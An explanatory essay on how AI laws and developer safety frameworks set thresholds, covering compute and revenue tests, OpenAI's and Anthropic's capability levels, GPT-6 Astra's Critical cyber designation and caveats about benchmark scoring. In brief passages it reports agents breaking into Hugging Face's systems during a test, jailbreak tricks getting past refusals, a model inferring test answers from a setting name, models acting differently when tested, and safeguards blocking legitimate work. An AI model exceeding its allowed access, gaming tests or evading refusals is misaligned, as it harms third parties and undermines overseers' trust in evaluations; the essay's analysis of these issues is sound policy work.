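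SB 53 narrows its strict band by counting a company as large only if it exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds. A start-up with high spending but low revenue therefore falls outside the band, and no other measure can bring it in. A law could instead apply the full duties to any frontier developer with either high revenue or high spending, which would cover the start-up but still exempt a company with neither.

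California's yearly review could lead to such a change. The Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can find out its status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, since many AI developers are private companies that don't publish accounts. The department must also consider whether the definition of a large developer covers "well-resourced" ones, a description that fits the start-up better than its revenue suggests.

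### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and argue that a law on the most advanced AI should cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds a set amount, instead of using a model's properties to decide who is covered. Finance and insurance regulators already supervise at the company level, partly because products in those industries change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

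They argue, in part, that training compute has become a worse guide to capability, mainly because of reasoning models. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a legal definition of training compute would last. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, its total compute could grow without limit. A company might also use a model above the compute threshold to discover a better design, then use it to train a powerful model below the threshold. They accept that lawmakers could answer each of these questions, but expect the answers to be intricate and to differ between states.

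The three state laws have partly avoided that last problem by using almost the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the result a de facto national standard. But the shared definition doesn't mention failed runs or synthetic data, so regulators in different states could still interpret it differently.

Another argument is that some dangers come from what a company does rather than from any one model. An employee might sabotage internal safety systems, or a competitor might steal a new training method. Suppose a company trains five specialised models with 8 × 10²⁵ operations each and connects them into one system. The company has used 4 × 10²⁶ operations in all, but SB 53 does not apply to it because none of its models exceeds the law's threshold. A test based on the company's total spending could cover it.

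Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that regulators know too little about these risks to define dangerous properties in advance, and that a law should therefore help the public and the government learn about them. They count only five to ten American companies working at the frontier, few enough to supervise closely. Their proposal leaves other kinds of AI, such as systems that process insurance claims, to other laws.

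One objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. If efficiency triples each year, matching a $70 million model would cost about $2.6 million after three years. A company spending that little would be far below any threshold meant for the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal targets new dangers, which the biggest spenders will probably encounter first, so it helps less once an ability is cheap to develop. California's legislature accepted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law, though by then the models could already be in use.

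A new company poses a different problem because it may be spending heavily but have no record from the year before. Lawmakers could count planned spending, much as SB 53 counts the compute a developer intends to use.

Revenue has a longer delay. Suppose the start-up releases its model in March 2027 and earns $900 million by the end of the year. It would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, because the laws use the previous year's revenue. Under the Illinois bill it would have another 90 days before the audit requirement applied, so the public could have used the model for a year before the company had to hire an auditor. This is an argument against the revenue tests that the states adopted, but not against the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, since a company normally spends the money before it has anything to sell.

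A spending test also has weaknesses. A company that uses the same chips for AI research and for serving customers must divide the cost between them, and has an incentive to assign less of it to research. A spending test alone would also cover a film-streaming company that spends heavily on recommending films. Keeping a compute threshold as well would exclude that company, but would bring back the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid. For the start-up, New York's original test was probably better than its replacement.

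### Relief for mid-sized companies in the EU

The EU also gives relief by company size, but not from its rules for the most powerful models. The AI Act already eased some duties for small and medium-sized firms, which have fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that took effect in July 2026, extends some of this relief to *small mid-caps*. The European Commission's 2025 definition of these covers firms that are too large for the first category but have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

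The relief mainly concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. Small mid-caps can provide simpler technical documentation. Their maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, instead of the higher. For a firm with €100 million of turnover, this reduces the maximum from €15 million to €3 million. A recruitment system made by a small firm is still high-risk, and the firm must still manage the system's risks.

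For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the higher maximum fine applies whatever the company's size. The start-up with $40 million in yearly revenue would have the same basic duties in Europe as the established company with $20 billion, and could be fined up to €15 million, more than a third of its revenue.

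## Capability thresholds set by AI developers

The American state laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but let them decide much of what it contains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks before California passed SB 53. Under these frameworks, a model's band depends on what it can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. The developer uses tests to decide whether a model has reached it.

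### Two companies' levels for biological weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. OpenAI wrote it to prevent severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; California sets a far lower threshold in its definition of a catastrophic risk.

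In each area, a model reaches the *High* level if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the *Critical* level if it creates a new kind of danger. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, *CB-1* and *CB-2*, that are divided at nearly the same point. At both companies, the lower level concerns beginners making known weapons, and the upper level mainly concerns new weapons that only rare experts could develop today.

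| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Upper level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help | CB-2: could stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon |
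| Tests | Question sets and prediction tasks with numerical cut-offs, plus outside testers | Exercises run by people, plus automated tests |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | Anthropic |
| Safeguards | At High, protection against misuse before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Protection against chemical and biological misuse for models treated as CB-1 |

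*CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of the basic training that CB-1 assumes. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. Because that baseline is fixed, a model does not drop out of the High band when competitors release equally capable ones, though it could eventually stop meeting the European Union's definition of high-impact capabilities for that reason.

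At both companies, the people who decide a model's band work for the business that wants to sell it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, and senior management can accept or reject its recommendations.

### Anthropic's line between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It judged that the model met CB-1 because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2 because it could not functionally replace the rare experts on whom new weapons depend. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 in the same band that month, and had placed Opus 5 there in July.

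A model's band largely determines its safeguards. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted.

The margin below CB-2 now seems thin. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the *system card* (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model) from June 2026, covers an earlier version, Mythos 5. Anthropic also put that model below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

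Whether such help amounts to CB-2 depends on the definition's wording, which Anthropic had recently changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older version described a model that assists "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer one requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to satisfy. A model that made a team of experts twice as fast might meet the old definition but not the new one. The effect of rewording a definition is much harder to measure than the size of a change to a numerical cut-off, such as a government's move from $50 billion to $250 billion.

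According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy the company adopted in February puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic relies on judgement partly because Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the tests.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September finding, notes that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that need many hours of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dates from May. Human exercises probably resemble the real danger more closely than automated tests do, but outsiders rarely have the resources to repeat them.

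### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model that the company placed at its Critical level, for cyberattacks. A model can reach that level in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

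On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after several days of tests it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. In effect, OpenAI presumed that Astra was in the strict band while it collected more evidence. It isolated the computers on which it tested Astra, encrypted the model's weights, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls.

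OpenAI was already dealing with a failure of its safeguards. Earlier that summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power it needed.

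On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, detailed the evidence. In the most realistic tests, OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into widely used software. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to turn an ordinary user account on a well-protected operating system into one with full control within 12 hours.

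In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real products. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The definition requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system in detail, and Irregular's results suggest that Astra still could not compromise the best-protected targets. OpenAI could have made a respectable case for keeping Astra at High. It chose the stricter band, which was probably right, because failing to identify a model that can attack such systems would be far worse than restricting a slightly weaker one.

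The designation did not stop the release. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while assessing the model, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and then decided the safeguards were good enough. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

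The biggest change was in who could use Astra's cyber abilities. At first only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced ones, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI measured the difference by asking Astra for *proof-of-concept exploits*, which are working demonstrations that a flaw can be used in an attack. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. The danger posed by the same model therefore depends heavily on who is using it, and OpenAI sorts its users into bands as well as its models.

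In a test that used tricks to get around the model's training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests. About one in twelve therefore got past this layer of protection, though OpenAI has others. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

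### A test score is also a proxy

Capability tests are a closer proxy for danger than a count of training operations, but most are still indirect. The danger is that someone makes a weapon, while the usual test measures whether a model can answer questions about laboratory work. OpenAI uses four such tests to judge whether a model has reached its High threshold in biology. For three of them, the cut-off is roughly the score that the best fifth of human experts achieved. For the test of tacit knowledge, which people normally gain only through practice, the cut-off is the score obtained by using the experts' most common answer to each question.

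| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. To get a question right, the test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 per cent, and Astra scored more than twice that.

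All-or-nothing scoring makes that gap look larger. Suppose every question has six statements. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets 23 per cent of the questions right, while someone who is correct 90 per cent of the time gets 53 per cent. If they were scored by statement, they would get 78 and 90 per cent. Both methods are valid, but a cut-off chosen for one would be meaningless under the other.

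How refusals are scored matters even more, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and declined to answer 16 fully. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, which moved Astra's score from well below the cut-off to well above it. As a result, Astra exceeded the cut-off on three of the four tests instead of two.

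OpenAI has a good reason to make the adjustment, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and someone could find a way around the refusal. But the model would probably have got some of the 16 wrong, so 90 per cent is an upper limit. Testing a version of the model not trained to refuse gives a better estimate, and OpenAI did this when testing for its Critical level in biology.

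The cut-offs are less precise than they look. Only 12 experts took the test on unpublished protocols, so just two or three scored above the 80th percentile, and a different 12 might have produced a noticeably different cut-off. The Critical level has no comparable group of experts to base cut-offs on, because it concerns whether a model can do things that few people can. OpenAI set most of the Critical cut-offs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them is difficult. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a virus's outer shell will package genetic material. The cut-off is a correlation of 0.6 between predictions and laboratory results, and Astra reached 0.528. Astra was also below the cut-offs on the other three new or continuing tests, so OpenAI kept it at High.

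### Novices in a laboratory

A randomised trial can directly test how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory, which comparing the model with experts on written tests cannot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and the rest without. Of those with access, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

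If a model that beats experts at virology questions could also guide a beginner through the work, the group with AI help should have done much better. OpenAI treats Astra as High partly because it thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles to making a weapon. It accepts that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

The trial is still weak evidence that AI gives no help. Four of the 77 people in the AI group finished, compared with five of the 76 in the other group, so one more success with AI would have made the rates almost equal. If AI had really doubled the chance of finishing, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. Completing the whole sequence is also a demanding measure, because someone who got through most of the steps with AI's help counts as a failure.

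The novices used models from mid-2025, more than a year before Astra came out, so the trial doesn't show how a beginner would have done with Astra. It also didn't address the upper levels at either company, which mainly concern helping or replacing experts. For now, the trial is a reason not to treat a high test score, such as Astra's in virology, as proof of danger, but it is too small and too old to justify relaxing the safeguards.

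### How the testing method changes the result

The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on how success is counted. Irregular gave Astra ten long cyberattack scenarios and let it try each of them several times. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded at least once in six and averaged 27 per cent. Astra's score is therefore 1.5 times its predecessor's by the first measure and more than twice by the second. The first measure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying without being noticed, and the second is more relevant if a failed attempt raises the alarm.

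The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores for Astra, from the day of its release, on puzzle environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the program that connects a model to a test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, but a regulator that wanted to know the most a model could do would look at the higher score, because buyers can also use good software. A legal threshold of 80 per cent would need to specify the harness, since Astra would fall below it with the first and above it with the second.

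Scores can also be too high because similar problems were in the model's training data. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one, from a later year, that was in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. These results are stronger evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

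Small mistakes in a test can also give away answers. In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told how many did. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one did because the name of a setting on the test computer included "single_true".

Other errors make scores too low. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better instructions, more time or further training might bring out abilities its testers missed. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

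### Testing models or counting compute

Capability tests can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. They also distinguish between dangers. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cyberattacks, at High for biology and below High for AI research. A regulator could not have learned from Astra's single training-compute figure that the cyber safeguards needed the most attention.

The main disadvantage is that results come late. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra only once it had a model to test, and took another 25 days to reach a conclusion. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, but a developer cannot be sure it needs them until it has built much of the model. If someone steals the weights in the meantime, restricting access at release will not help.

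Good tests are also expensive. The expert-led cyber tests ran for many hours with up to 64 copies of the model working together, and laboratory trials need people, equipment and months of work. Tests also quickly become too easy. OpenAI retired both of its named tests for the High level in cybersecurity because models were scoring too close to full marks, and was considering retiring two of its four biology tests. A law that named a test and score could be out of date within a year, much sooner than most of the dollar thresholds in banking.

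The conflict of interest may be harder to fix. Relying on developers' tests means letting them assess their own models, choose the methods and decide what counts as a dangerous result. Astra's designation shows that a company can decide against its commercial interest. But nobody outside Anthropic can be sure whether a stricter reading of CB-2 would have changed the result for Mythos 5.1, and a company under more pressure might interpret every doubtful case in its own favour. Outside testers such as Irregular and SecureBio reduce this problem only if the developer gives them enough access and time.

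A rule based only on capability has another gap, since a developer that runs no tests never finds out that its model has crossed a threshold. Regulators can fill this gap by requiring tests for models above a compute cut-off. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, five of them dangerous, and a full set of tests costs $2 million per model. Testing every model would cost $200 million. If the 15 models with the most compute include four of the dangerous ones, testing only those 15 would cost $30 million. The regulator would still need a way to require tests for the fifth dangerous model, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below its cut-off.

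### What experts thought

Many experts would accept this division of labour, though with little enthusiasm for compute. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), a white paper from researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 experts invited in September and October 2024, 166 took part. Scores run from −2 (strong disagreement) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (strong agreement).

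| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm | 1.07 |
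| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be training-compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts preferred capability thresholds to compute thresholds, even though they doubted the tests. They strongly opposed letting companies set the thresholds alone, which is roughly how High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2 were set. They did not want governments to set them alone either (−0.42). They preferred panels of companies, governments, academics and the people affected (1.08), and wanted accredited outsiders to check whether a model had crossed a threshold (1.28).

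In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents from private companies were less supportive than others of using compute to choose systems for further scrutiny, with an average score of −0.17 against 0.79. They were also less worried about the limits of current tests. They may understand the practical problems better, or they may simply dislike regulation. The group probably had only about a dozen people, since every average reported for it is a multiple of one-twelfth.

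Schuett and colleagues describe their results as suggestive. Many participants came from an existing network of policy experts, and the survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. The survey also predates most of the evidence on reasoning models and all of the decisions about Astra and Mythos, so the experts might answer differently now.

### A shared measure of capability

OpenAI has since proposed common limits for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before any model passed an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with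 other tests. It did not say how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

Perplexity comes directly from the loss that scaling laws predict:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

It is therefore between compute and capability in the chain that leads to risk. It would account for a developer's efficiency, which training compute does not. Developers can also calculate it without hiring virologists or building new cyberattack challenges.

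Perplexity is harder to compare between companies because their models may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 2,500, but one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The first has an average loss of 2.5 per token and a perplexity of 12.2, while the second has an average loss of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4. The second looks much better only because its tokens are shorter. Measuring loss per character would correct this, but companies would also have to agree on the text and make sure that no model had trained on it.

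InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies. He also accepts that perplexity does not capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, which have produced much of the recent progress. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.
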